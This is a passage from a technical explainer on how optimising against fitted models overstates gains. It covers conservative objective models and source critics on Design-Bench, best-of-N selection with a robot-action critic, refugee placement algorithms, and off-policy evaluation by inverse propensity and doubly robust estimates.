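Researchers on image recognition had seen the same effect. An *adversarial example* is an input changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Trabucco and colleagues credit *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) with a simple way of making them. The method computes the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the image and changes the pixels in the direction that increases the error. A designer who runs gradient ascent on a fitted model does nearly the same calculation, but without intending to fool the model.

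The example with 300 weights helps explain why the changes can be so slight. A unit step moves a typical feature by only about 0.06 but raises the prediction by 2, because all 300 small changes raise it.

The two problems need somewhat different solutions. A slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, so it is reasonable to train the classifier to give nearly the same answer for nearby images. But a small change to a design can make a real difference to its value. Trabucco and colleagues therefore think that smoothing the model may not work when the true value changes abruptly, and propose making the model pessimistic instead.

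### Conservative objective models

Their method changes how the network learns. At each training step, the computer takes a design from the records and runs gradient ascent on the current version of the network, for 50 steps. The design it reaches is one that the network probably overrates. Training then lowers the prediction for designs reached in this way and raises the prediction for recorded designs, while also fitting the recorded values. In symbols, it minimises

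$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{records}}\big[(\hat V(x) - y)^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{reached}}\big[\hat V(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{records}}\big[\hat V(x)\big]\Big).$$

The first term is the ordinary squared error. The second is the average gain that the network predicts from gradient ascent on its own output, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily that gain is penalised. The overestimates remain if $\alpha$ is too small, and the search can't leave the records if $\alpha$ is too large. The method adjusts $\alpha$ during training to hold the predicted gain below a limit, which is the same for all tasks of one type.

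The search is plain gradient ascent on the trained network. It starts from the best recorded design and takes 50 steps, the same number as in training. Matching the number of steps keeps the search within the region where training has lowered the predictions.

For a linear model, penalising the predicted gain amounts to ridge regression, because ascent moves a design along $\hat w$, which makes the predicted gain proportional to $|\hat w|^2$. In the machine part example, the penalty would shrink the 300 weights and correct the forecast without improving their direction. It would also shrink the weight on the coating to zero, because the coating never varied in the records and so they don't constrain its weight. The penalty therefore deals mainly with the feature that never varied, and does less about ordinary noise. The effect on a neural network is harder to work out, but the same tendency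 seems likely.

Trabucco and colleagues prove that with a large enough $\alpha$, the model's predictions for designs reached by ascent are on average no higher than the designs' true values. The proof assumes that the true value changes only gradually with the design, and it uses an idealised account of how neural networks learn. Because the result holds only on average, the model can still overrate a particular design.

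Conservative models were compared with plain gradient ascent on seven tasks from Design-Bench, a collection of design problems with recorded data. Each method proposed 128 designs, and the main score was the true value of the best one. After the scores were put on a common scale and averaged across tasks, conservative models scored 0.985, plain ascent scored 0.750, and plain ascent on the average prediction of several networks scored 0.852. Averaging predictions reduces the errors that differ between networks but not the errors they share.

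The median of the 128 designs gives a better idea of what to expect from a single proposal. Here are the figures for six of the tasks, each averaged over eight trials:

| Task | Best recorded design | Plain ascent, median | Conservative model, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of the Ant robot | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| Body of the D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Controller of the Hopper robot | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.375 |
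| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| DNA binding, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.497 |
| Ribosome loading, 50 letters | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.608 |

On the three robot tasks, plain ascent typically produces a design much worse than the best one already recorded, and the conservative model avoids most of the damage. On superconductors and DNA binding, plain ascent does better than the conservative model, so pessimism can also make the result worse. There are only 65,536 DNA sequences of eight letters, and probably few of them are very unlike the recorded ones.

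The conservative model's typical proposal is at most slightly better than the best recorded design, except on DNA binding, and for the Hopper controller it is far worse. The method is better at avoiding bad proposals than at finding excellent ones. Trabucco and colleagues tracked the true value during the search and found that the conservative model kept most of its gains, while plain ascent could do well after a well-chosen number of steps but soon got worse. Someone with only the records cannot tell what that number is.

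### Testing one design or 128

The best-of-128 score effectively requires 128 real tests and counts only the best result. That suits a laboratory that can synthesise 128 proteins in a batch, but it is much less informative for a doctor choosing a dose for one patient.

*Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization* (Yao, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) reports both the usual score, which is the best true value among a method's top 128 designs, and the true value of the top-ranked design alone. On the DNA binding task, the design that plain gradient ascent ranked first had a true value of 0.429, slightly below the best recorded design, while the best of its top 128 had a value of 0.977. A method can therefore do very well on the usual score even if its top-ranked design is no improvement on the recorded ones.

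Their remedy is to keep the search among designs that resemble the records. They train another network, the *source critic*, to give high scores to recorded designs and low scores to the designs that the search proposes. The search should then maximise the predicted value among designs that look at least as typical as the average record. In practice it maximises

$$\hat V(x) - \lambda\big(\bar c - c(x)\big),$$

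where $c(x)$ is the critic's score for a design and $\bar c$ is the average score of the recorded ones. The algorithm recalculates the weight $\lambda$ as the search goes on. Yao and colleagues combined this penalty with gradient ascent and with Bayesian optimisation, a search method that decides where to look next by keeping track of its own uncertainty. They ranked sixteen methods on eight tasks, with 1 as the best possible rank:

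| Method | Average rank, one design tested | Average rank, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| Ascent with source critic | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Conservative model | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| Bayesian optimisation with source critic | 3.8 | 3.0 |

The critic improves both kinds of search. With ascent, though, the conservative model is still better when only one design is tested. Average ranks also obscure some very poor results. On a standard test function of two variables, the conservative model's choice had a value of −3,099, compared with −245 for plain ascent and −13 for the best recorded point.

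One task in this comparison shows where the errors come from. The aim is to find a molecule that repels water, with a penalty for rings of atoms. Only 6.7% of the recorded molecules contain a carbon ring, and 2.7% contain two or more. The fitted model's typical error was 4.6 over all molecules but 25.5 for those with at least two rings. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation proposed a molecule with two rings. Over ten runs, its first choice scored −52.5 on average, compared with 21.3 when the source critic was used and 11.3 for the best recorded molecule. Results varied greatly between runs. With 128 tests, the ordinary version scored higher, at 135 against 122. A search that moves far from the recorded molecules may find an excellent one if there are enough real tests to identify it.

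In Design-Bench, the "true" score for the superconductor, fluorescent protein and ribosome tasks comes from a random forest or a neural network rather than a measurement, as the tasks' full names show. This is the second-model check from the first section, and it has the same weakness, which is that the two models can share errors. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) leaves the superconductor and Hopper tasks out of its main comparison because earlier work had found their scoring inaccurate and noisy. Plain ascent's good result on superconductors therefore deserves less confidence than its good result on DNA binding.

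Dao and colleagues also criticise conservative models for covering only the region that a short ascent reaches, which is a small part of the space outside the data. This is true, but the search stops after the same number of steps, so it stays roughly in that region. The criticism is stronger if a designer uses the same model with a different search.

IGNITE penalises a model whose average prediction changes a lot when its parameters change slightly. The rationale is that if the true function corresponds to parameters close to the fitted ones, a model that is insensitive to such changes must be close to the true function. The penalty uses the gradient with respect to the *parameters*, whereas ascent uses the gradient with respect to the design. In a linear model the penalty would have no effect, because the gradient of the average prediction with respect to the weights is the average record,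 whatever the weights are.

They added the penalty to eleven existing methods on four tasks. It raised the best-of-128 score in 35 of 44 cases, and the average gain in those 35 was about 0.019. Good designs usually score between 0.6 and 1, so this gain is small, and it is often smaller than the variation between runs. On the Ant robot, the penalty raised the score of plain ascent from 0.303 to 0.320, whereas the best recorded design scored 0.565 and the conservative model scored 0.897. It made almost no difference to the conservative model.

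It is hard to say which of these methods is best now. Dao and colleagues did not test the source critic. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (April 2026) tests nine competing methods, including plain ascent and conservative models, but neither the source critic nor IGNITE. Some of the newer competitors do not predict values. One learns only to rank designs, and another learns to map a desired score directly to a design.

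*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) still describes methods that use gradient ascent on a fitted model as depending critically on the model's reliability at the designs the search visits, and *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026) calls extrapolation the remaining limitation of these methods.

### Robot actions close to the data and far from it

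So far, gradient ascent has looked more dangerous than choosing from a list. In *Adjoint Guidance Flow*, Kim, Jun and colleagues (2026) found a case where the opposite was true. They studied robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the ball on the plate" into a short sequence of movements. For each task they also trained a *critic*, which estimates the value of such a sequence, on a limited number of the policy's own attempts. The critic was already somewhat pessimistic, because its score was the average of ten networks' estimates minus half their standard deviation.

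One way to use the critic is best-of-N selection. Every time the robot needs a new sequence, it carries out the highest-scoring of N random candidates from the policy. With a policy called MolmoAct2, on four sets of simulated tasks, this had disastrous results:

| Task set | Success of the policy alone | Best of 4 | Best of 8 | Best of 16 | Predicted advantage, from N = 4 to N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
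| Goal | 75.4% | 10.4% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.22 to 0.45 |
| Object | 83.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.22 to 0.36 |
| Spatial | 75.8% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| LIBERO-10 | 65.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.11 to 0.17 |

The predicted advantage is the critic's score for the chosen candidate minus its average score for all N candidates. It would rise with N even if the critic were perfect, because the highest of sixteen scores tends to lie further above the average than the highest of four. The simultaneous fall in success is what shows over-optimisation.

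Choosing among four ordinary candidates can do this because the robot chooses repeatedly during a task, even though a candidate taken at random is what the policy would have done. If a task took thirty choices and each had a 7% chance of ruining the attempt, only about 11% of attempts would succeed.

Kim and colleagues also used the same critic more gently, to adjust a movement while the policy was generating it. The policy starts from random noise and refines it in several stages, and at each stage the method can add a small correction in the direction that raises the critic's score. Three versions of this method had success rates of 76.0% to 76.4% on the Goal tasks, slightly above the policy alone. The version named in their paper's title, in which a small network learns to predict the corrections, gained 1.1 points on average over the four sets.

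Some of that gain comes from selection, because they chose the strength of the correction by how well it did on the same tasks. In a further test, they chose the strength using all tasks but one and tried it on the remaining task. The average gain then fell to about a quarter of a point for their own version and to 0.8 points for a version that uses the critic's gradient directly. So in these simulations the corrections may not have helped much, but they clearly did no serious harm.

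A trial on a real robot gives better evidence of a benefit, because the strength of the corrections was set from the simulations rather than from the trial. Over 75 attempts, the policy alone succeeded 67% of the time, and the version with the learned corrections succeeded 84% of the time. The version that uses the critic's gradient directly succeeded 68% of the time.

Kim and colleagues explain the difference by distance from the data. Small corrections keep a movement close to what the policy would have done anyway, and the data contain many examples of such movements. Independent candidates can differ a great deal from one another, and the highest score tends to go to a rare one that the critic overrates because the data contain few like it. This fits the linear example, where a step of length 0.1 has a predicted gain of 0.2 and a true gain of 0.05. The prediction is exaggerated by the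 same factor as for a long step, but such a short step can't do much damage.

If they are right, the number of candidates is a poor guide to how risky a search is. There were only four candidates, all from the policy that had produced the critic's training data. But a movement that the policy rarely produces can be almost absent from a limited set of records. The critic's ten networks all learned from the same records, so they could give nearly the same wrong score, and subtracting half of their standard deviation would then hardly lower it.

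The explanation is plausible but unproven. Kim and colleagues checked for simpler faults, such as a critic with its scores reversed, but they do not report how rare the chosen movements were. Best-of-N also caused no collapse with the two other policies they tested, and success stayed within about two points of the policy alone. One could test the explanation by measuring how far each chosen movement is from the nearest ones in the critic's records and checking whether the failures occur where that distance is greatest.

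## Refugee placement and gains that only the model predicts

An agency that places refugees cannot test a placement before relying on it, as a laboratory can with a new molecule. It must wait months to see who finds work, and it never learns how the same people would have done in another city. Researchers have therefore often used one fitted model both to choose the placements and to predict their benefits.

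### How the placement algorithms work

Resettlement agencies in the United States send newly arrived families to local offices around the country. Some families must go where their relatives live. The others, called *free cases*, can go to any office with room. The agencies report whether each refugee has a job 90 days after arrival.

Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues (2018), in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, proposed choosing the placements in three steps.

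1. For each location, they fit a separate model to the records of refugees who went there. It predicts employment from characteristics such as country of origin, language, education and age. Every new arrival then has a predicted chance of employment in every location.
2. They combine these predictions into a score for each family, the chance that at least one member finds work. If two adults have chances of 30% and 20%, the score is $1 - 0.7\times 0.8 = 44\%$.
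3. They assign families to locations so that the total score is as high as possible.

The third step is an *integer programme*, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers:

$$\max_z \sum_i \sum_j s_{ij}\,z_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j z_{ij} = 1, \qquad \sum_i z_{ij} \le c_j.$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score of family $i$ in location $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the family goes there and 0 if not. The constraints require that each family goes to exactly one location and that location $j$ receives at most $c_j$ families.

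Bansak and colleagues capped each location at the number of families it had actually received, so the algorithm can't succeed by sending everybody to the cities with the most jobs. The gain has to come from what they call synergies, where some refugees benefit more than others from a particular place. In Switzerland, for example, speaking French helps more in the French-speaking cantons.

Bansak and colleagues tested the method on 919 free refugees who had arrived in the United States in the third quarter of 2016. Of these, 34% actually found work, and the models predicted that 48% would have done so under the new placements, a relative gain of 41%. For 888 refugees in Switzerland, the actual rate was 15% and the predicted rate was 26%, a relative gain of 73%. The models were fitted without these refugees' outcomes, but the same models both chose the placements and predicted the higher rates.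 Bansak and colleagues wrote that a randomised controlled trial would be the ideal test.

Ahani, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Placement Optimization in Refugee Resettlement*, developed similar software, Annie MOORE, for a US agency. They fitted a single model for all locations using the *LASSO*, a regression that penalises the absolute sizes of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero. They predicted gains of 22% to 38%. As a check, they drew new samples from the original records with replacement and refitted the model to each, a method called the *bootstrap*. The refitted models also predicted gains for the same placements, and their predictions were close together.

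### A simulation in which no placement can help

In February 2026 Bastani and colleagues tested this kind of evaluation on artificial refugees. They matched the characteristics, the number of records and the sizes of 43 locations to the US data in the 2018 paper. They then set each refugee's chance of employment to

$$\tfrac12 f_X(\text{refugee}) + \tfrac12 f_L(\text{location}).$$

Suppose some refugees are more employable than others and some locations have more jobs, but a better location raises every refugee's chance of employment by the same amount. For example, two refugees have values of 0.6 and 0.2, two cities have values of 0.5 and 0.1, and each refugee's chance of finding a job is the average of their own value and their city's. If the first refugee goes to the first city and the second to the second, their chances are 55% and 15%. If they swap, both chances are 35%. The expected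 number of jobs is 0.7 either way, and no assignment that fills the same places can raise it.

They fitted three kinds of model to 33,000 refugees and used each to place 1,000 free refugees:

- a LASSO regression for all locations, as in the work of Ahani and colleagues;
- an *honest random forest* for each location, which uses some records to decide how to divide refugees into groups and others to estimate the groups' employment rates;
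- boosted decision trees for each location, as in the work of Bansak and colleagues.

The boosted trees predicted that the placements chosen using their estimates would raise employment by around 60%, but the true gain was zero. The other two kinds of model predicted smaller false gains here but larger ones under other settings, so Bastani and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these results. All three had passed the usual tests of accuracy and calibration.

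Noise alone could account for some of the predicted gain. If the predictions had independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the highest prediction among 43 equally good options would be about 11 points too high, which is about a third of the 34% employment rate. Limits on places would reduce the effect.

The bootstrap did not solve the problem. For the LASSO, the refitted models predicted a false gain at least as large as the original model's. For the boosted trees, the false gain shrank but remained large. For the honest forests, most of the false gain disappeared, though in other versions of the simulation their estimates were wrong by sizeable amounts in both directions. A bootstrap sample typically contains about 63% of the original records, so a model refitted to it repeats many of the original model's chance errors.

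The simulation shows that the method can predict a gain of 60% when there is none, so a predicted gain of 41% is weak evidence of a real one. It does not show that the real placements were useless, because real employment may well depend on synergies. According to the listed procedure, Bastani and colleagues repeated the evaluation 250 times with new refugees to place but did not redraw the original training records, so the spread of the results leaves out variation from those records. They also did not try a second model fitted to entirely separate records.

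### A straight line fitted to a tent

Two small examples by the same authors show why separate records would not necessarily help. The first is the earlier example of message length, where the true value is shaped like a tent. With the peak at 0.9 instead of 0.99, the value of a treatment $t$ between 0 and 1 is

$$f(t) = \begin{cases} t/0.9 & \text{if } t \le 0.9,\\ (1-t)/0.1 & \text{if } t > 0.9.\end{cases}$$

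The past treatments are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An analyst with unlimited data fits a line through the origin, $\hat f(t) = \beta t$, by least squares. The slope that minimises the average squared error is

$$\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[t f(t)]}{\mathbb{E}[t^2]} = \frac{0.27 + 0.0467}{1/3} = 0.95,$$

where 0.27 comes from the rising side of the tent and 0.0467 from the falling side. The line is highest at $t = 1$, so the analyst chooses that treatment and expects a value of 0.95. The true value is 0, whereas $t = 0.9$ would have given 1.

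The average of $f(t)^2$ is 1/3, so the mean squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(t)^2] - \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[t^2] = \frac{1 - 0.95^2}{3} = 0.0325.$$

This looks small, but the variance of the true value is only 0.083, so the line explains about 61% of it. The example becomes more troubling as the peak moves to the right. With the peak at 0.99, the line explains 96% of the variance.

Suppose a second analyst collects unlimited new records and fits another line. The slope is again 0.95, so the second model confirms the forecast of 0.95 for the chosen treatment. With limited data, the two slopes would differ slightly, but both would be close to 0.95. The error comes from the model's linear form, which is the same in both fits.

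The recorded outcomes would reveal the mistake, because treatments between 0.95 and 1 had an average value of 0.25, while the line predicts 0.93. An analyst would see this on a plot when there is one treatment variable, but dozens of characteristics and locations create far too many regions to inspect.

### A location that few refugees went to

The tent example depends on a model that can't represent the true relationship, but the model in Bastani and colleagues' second example can represent it. This model is the ridge regression from the clinic example, with locations in place of times of day, and we can now calculate the size of the false gain.

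Let $t$ be 1 for a refugee sent to location B and 0 for one sent to A, and suppose that almost everybody went to B. Each refugee has one characteristic $x$, which follows a standard normal distribution. The true outcome is $bx$ plus noise in both locations, with $b$ positive, so placement makes no difference. The model is

$$\hat V = \beta_1 t + \beta_2 x + \beta_3 t x.$$

Again, the records determine little more than the sum $\beta_2 + \beta_3 = b$, and the penalty splits $b$ about evenly between the two coefficients. The model therefore predicts $bx$ at B and $bx/2$ at A.

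The maximiser sends refugees with positive $x$ to B and those with negative $x$ to A. The average of $x$ over the positive half of the distribution, counting everybody else as zero, is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4. The predicted average outcome is therefore

$$b\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} - \frac b2\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} = \frac{b}{2\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.2\,b.$$

The true average is zero wherever the refugees go, so the whole gain is false.

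A second ridge regression on separate records makes the same split, so it also predicts a gain of $0.2b$. With ordinary least squares, the estimate of $\beta_3$ is pure error, say $e$ in the first sample and $e'$ in the second. The first model predicts a gain of $0.4\,|e|$, which is never negative. For the same placements, the second predicts a gain of $0.4\,e'$ if $e$ was positive and $-0.4\,e'$ if it was negative. Because $e'$ is independent of $e$, the second model's predicted gain averages to zero, which is correct. With ridge regression it doesn't, because the errors in both samples are about $b/2$.

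How evenly the penalty splits $b$ depends on the penalty's strength. Suppose 1% of refugees went to A and there are plenty of records. In this table, the penalty's strength is the weight on the sum of squared coefficients relative to the weight on the average squared error.

| Penalty | Coefficient of $x$ | Coefficient of $tx$ | False gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.50b$ | $0.45b$ | $0.18b$ |
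| 0.01 | $0.67b$ | $0.33b$ | $0.13b$ |
| 0.001 | $0.92b$ | $0.08b$ | $0.03b$ |

Even the strongest of these penalties raises the mean squared error by less than $0.005b^2$, so a test of predictive accuracy would barely reveal the problem. But the false gain disappears if the penalty becomes small compared with the share of refugees at A. Bastani and colleagues prove that the false gain can persist as the sample grows, but their proof also makes location A rarer and keeps the penalty at least 64 times A's share of refugees. The result concerns options that remain rare, a realistic worry for an agency with many small offices.

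### How common the practice is

Bastani and colleagues also looked at how other researchers evaluate optimised decisions. They searched a business database for *Management Science* articles from 2015 to 2024 whose keywords concerned both estimation from data and either optimisation or policy, and found 875. They gave 39 labelled examples to the language model GPT-5.2 and used it to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 111 possibly relevant articles. They then read those in full and kept 55 that fitted a model to historical data, used it to optimise a decision and reported an improvement.

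Of the 55 articles, 53 used a model's predictions to calculate the improvement. In 35 of them, the same model was used to choose the decision. The other 18 used the same family of models with re-estimated parameters, as in the ridge example.

Many of the 53 articles gave no reason to trust the improvement they reported. The most common reason given by the others was predictive accuracy, in 25 articles, followed by stability when the model was refitted, in 19. Four fitted the evaluation model to separate data. Nine reported a confidence interval for the improvement, but none of the intervals accounted for the optimisation. Most of the articles were about revenue management or healthcare, and 35 used simple statistical models such as linear or logistic regression, so the problem is not mainly one of complex machine learning.

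The sample does not represent all research on data-driven decisions, because it comes from one journal and the language model was used to find abstracts that reported an improvement. The count also does not measure how many of the reported gains are false, since a model of a few prices with plenty of sales at each could give a fairly accurate forecast.

### Testing a policy against recorded outcomes

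If chance decided the past placements, the agency can check new ones by inverse propensity weighting, which uses only recorded outcomes. Let $A_i$ be the location where refugee $i$ really went, $g_i$ the one that the algorithm recommends, and $Y_i$ the outcome, 1 for employed and 0 for not. Let $\pi_i(a)$ be the probability that the old procedure would send this refugee to location $a$. The estimated employment rate under the recommendations is

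$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}} = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \frac{\mathbf 1(A_i = g_i)}{\pi_i(g_i)}\,Y_i,$$

where $\mathbf 1(A_i = g_i)$ is 1 if the refugee happened to go to the recommended location and 0 otherwise. To see why this works, consider one refugee whose recommended location had a probability of 5%. In 5% of cases the refugee's outcome there counts twenty times, and in the rest it counts zero. On average it counts once.

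Besides overlap, the method assumes that the old placements did not depend on unrecorded facts that also affect employment, and that one refugee's placement does not affect another's outcome. The second assumption could fail if the algorithm sends many people with similar skills to one city, where they compete for the same jobs.

The price is noise. A common version of the formula divides by the sum of the weights instead of $N$, which makes it somewhat more precise. Suppose the recommendations send the usual share of refugees to each of $K$ locations, and the employment rate $v$ is similar everywhere. A refugee recommended for a location with share $\pi$ adds variance in proportion to $(1-\pi)/\pi$. There are $N\pi$ such refugees, so the location adds $N(1-\pi)$. Summing over locations gives $N(K-1)$, however large or small they are, and the variance of the estimate is about

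$$\frac{(K-1)\,v(1-v)}{N}.$$

With 43 locations, 1,000 refugees and an employment rate of 34%, the standard deviation of the estimated rate is nearly 10 percentage points. A gain of 14 points, as in the 2018 paper, would be hard to distinguish from chance. To estimate the rate to within 3 points, the agency would need about 40,000 held-out free cases. The 2018 data contained only 33,782 refugees of all kinds over nearly six years.

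In the simulation, inverse propensity weighting was right on average, but its estimates varied too much to be useful. Bastani and colleagues call this situation "medium data". An agency with about 30,000 records can fit a model that passes the usual tests, but it can't precisely check the gains the model predicts.

A *doubly robust* estimate, also called augmented inverse propensity weighting, uses a model to reduce the noise. With $\hat\mu_i(a)$ as the model's prediction for refugee $i$ in location $a$, it is

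$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left[\hat\mu_i(g_i) + \frac{\mathbf 1(A_i = g_i)}{\pi_i(g_i)}\big(Y_i - \hat\mu_i(g_i)\big)\right].$$

The first term is the model's forecast. The second measures the forecast's error using the refugees who went to their recommended location, and corrects for it. The estimate is called doubly robust because, with enough data, it is right if either the model or the assignment probabilities are right. When those probabilities are known, it is unbiased however inaccurate the model is, as long as nobody used the test outcomes to fit the model or choose the placements.

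In the ridge example, the model forecasts a gain of $0.2b$. Refugees with negative $x$ who went to A have an average outcome of $bx$, while the model predicts $bx/2$. Averaged over all refugees, the correction is $-0.2b$, which exactly cancels the false gain. The corrected estimate isn't very precise, because only 1% of refugees went to A and each of them has a weight of 100. With $b = 1$, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and 10,000 test records, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.08. This would usually be precise enough to cast doubt on a predicted gain of 0.2, but not on one of 0.05.

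The doubly robust form is more precise when the model predicts individual outcomes well, because the weights then multiply small errors instead of whole outcomes. Whether a particular person finds a job within 90 days is hard to predict, so the improvement may be modest.

### New estimates for the real refugees

Bastani and colleagues had sent their criticism to both research groups before publishing it. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) reports what Bansak and several of his earlier co-authors found when they then applied these methods to the real data. They first re-examined the original models and placements for four quarters of arrivals. They then fitted Bayesian additive regression trees and used these new models to place the arrivals of 2016, either all together or as they came in. In some versions they merged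 all locations with less than 1% of refugees into one, which reduces the noise, and anyone assigned to the merged location was sent to one of the original locations in it at random.

The table gives the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The real employment rate was about 34%. All figures use each location's historical share as its probability.

| Models and placements | Model's own prediction | Inverse propensity weighting | Doubly robust |
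|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 models | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| 2018 models, small locations merged | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| New models, placed together | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| New models, placed together, merged | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |
| New models, placed on arrival | 6.8 | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) |
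| New models, placed on arrival, merged | 6.5 | 10.3 (0.3 to 20.3) | 14.5 (6.2 to 22.9) |

They also tried probabilities estimated from the refugees' characteristics, and a version of the doubly robust method that replaces the historical probability with the share of refugees recommended for a location who actually went there. All thirty of their estimates are positive, but six of the confidence intervals extend below zero and a seventh starts at zero.

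This is fairly good evidence that the placements would help, and much better evidence than the models' own forecasts. Bastani and colleagues accept it as establishing real gains. However, the thirty estimates are not independent, because they reuse the same outcomes from overlapping groups of refugees. The size of the gain is also very uncertain. For the original placements, the doubly robust interval runs from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 23.6.

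Bansak and colleagues go further and conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results. The data support this less firmly. The model's forecast for the original placements exceeds the doubly robust estimate by 3.6 points, with an interval of about −10 to 18 points. The models may therefore have predicted too small a gain, or the whole predicted gain of 13.2 points may have been false. The version with observed shares is more precise. Its interval for the gain, 1.1 to 20.6 points, excludes zero but is still consistent with most of the predicted gain being false.

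They suggest two reasons why their models might not overestimate the gains. Boosted trees are regularised in several ways, which may flatten the predictions and make the best matches look worse than they are. The newer models are Bayesian, and posterior means do not overstate the value of the chosen matches on average if the prior is reasonable, as in Smith and Winkler's remedy.

The first reason holds if the flattening is similar everywhere, but uneven flattening can create false gains. Suppose that in both a large and a small city, 40% of English speakers and 20% of other refugees find work. The large city's model predicts these rates correctly. The small city's model has few records, so its regularisation pulls the two rates together, to 32% and 28%. If an English speaker in the small city swaps places with a non-speaker in the large one, the English speaker's predicted chance of work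 rises from 32% to 40% and the non-speaker's from 20% to 28%. The models predict an extra 0.16 jobs, but the true expected number is unchanged. The same effect appeared in the ridge example, and it may explain part of the false gain that the boosted trees predicted in the simulation. In their newer work, Bansak and colleagues fit one model to all the small locations together, which should reduce the problem because those locations can share an estimate of how much English helps.

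### Choosing a policy that a test can confirm

A good policy may still fail to show a convincing gain in a noisy test. In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues proposed *inference-aware policy optimisation*, which takes the later test into account when choosing the policy. It considers both the expected gain over the old policy and the expected *z-score*, which is the gain divided by the standard error of its inverse propensity estimate. A z-score above about 2 is usually enough to call a gain statistically significant.

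The method lets a policy assign treatments at random, with different probabilities for different people. For one treatment and a control, it starts from each person's old probability $\pi_n^o$ of treatment and changes it to

$$\pi_n = \pi_n^o + c\,\frac{\tau_n}{\eta_n},$$

stopping at 0 or 1. Here $\tau_n$ is the predicted effect of the treatment on this person and $\eta_n$ is the variance of the inverse propensity estimate of that effect. As $c$ increases, the expected gain rises. The expected z-score stays constant until the first person's probability reaches 0 or 1, and then it falls. The useful policies run from that point to the one with the highest expected gain, which treats everybody with a positive predicted effect and nobody with a negative one.

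For example, suppose a pharmacy tossed a coin to decide which of 200 patients would get a reminder. The reminder raises some outcome by 0.2 for everyone, but the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5 for half of the patients and 2 for the others. (Measure the outcome so that its average is zero.)

| Policy | Less variable half | More variable half | Expected gain | Expected z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
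| Highest expected gain | all treated | all treated | 0.100 | 0.97 |
| Highest expected z-score | all treated | 53% treated | 0.053 | 2.06 |

The second policy gives up nearly half of the gain, but its expected z-score more than doubles. This is because it keeps the treatment probabilities for patients with more variable outcomes close to those of the old coin toss, so those outcomes barely affect the comparison between the two policies.

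Bastani and colleagues applied the method to a *megastudy*, a very large randomised trial with many treatments. The trial had assigned about 680,000 pharmacy patients to one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination or to no message. The researchers fitted honest random forests to data from 474,667 patients and held out 203,429. The forests predicted that choosing the message with the highest predicted effect for each patient would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. Inverse propensity weighting on the held-out patients gave an estimated increase of 3.5%, which was not significantly different from zero.

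The ordinary policy agreed with the trial's random assignment for only about 4.5% of the held-out patients, or some 9,000 people, so there was little data to test it on. One of the inference-aware policies had the same estimated gain, 3.5%, but its gain was significant at the 95% level. It gave about half of the patients a single fixed message and chose at random among several for the rest. A more cautious policy had about half that gain, significant at the 99% level, and always chose partly at random.

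The forests also greatly overestimated the gain for the inference-aware policies, so the held-out test is still necessary. Bastani and colleagues pick out these two policies by their gains and significance on the held-out patients. Because this selects from noisy results, the stated confidence levels are probably too high. In practice, one must choose a single policy before the test, and they give a rule for doing so based on the desired gain and z-score.

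They also ran three simulations of refugee placement with different amounts of synergy. The forests predicted very large gains in all three. With small synergies, the ordinary policy showed no significant gain, while inference-aware policies had similar gains that were significant at the 99% level. With medium synergies, the ordinary policy's gain was just significant at the 95% level, and the inference-aware policies' gains were again significant at the 99% level. With no synergies, no policy showed a significant gain.

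## Measuring which features of a text change an outcome

The pharmacy trial could measure the effect of each of its 22 messages because each one went to almost 30,000 patients on average. In most collections of text, such as complaints, biographies or course descriptions, nearly every text is unique, and one outcome per text is far too little to estimate the value of an exact wording. Analysts therefore study *features* that many texts share, such as politeness, length or a mention of military service.

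Unfortunately, features tend to occur together. Suppose the clinic has sent 200 different reminders, 100 polite and 100 blunt. Of the polite ones 80 are long, and of the blunt ones 20 are long. A short, blunt reminder gets a 20% reply rate, politeness adds 5 percentage points and length adds 10. The average reply rates are then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{polite:}\quad & 20 + 5 + 0.8\times 10 = 33\%,\\
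\text{blunt:}\quad & 20 + 0.2\times 10 = 22\%.
\end{aligned}$$

The 11-point difference is more than twice the true effect of politeness. Comparing only reminders of similar length would give the correct 5 points, but real texts differ in many ways besides length, and nobody has a complete list of the ones that matter.

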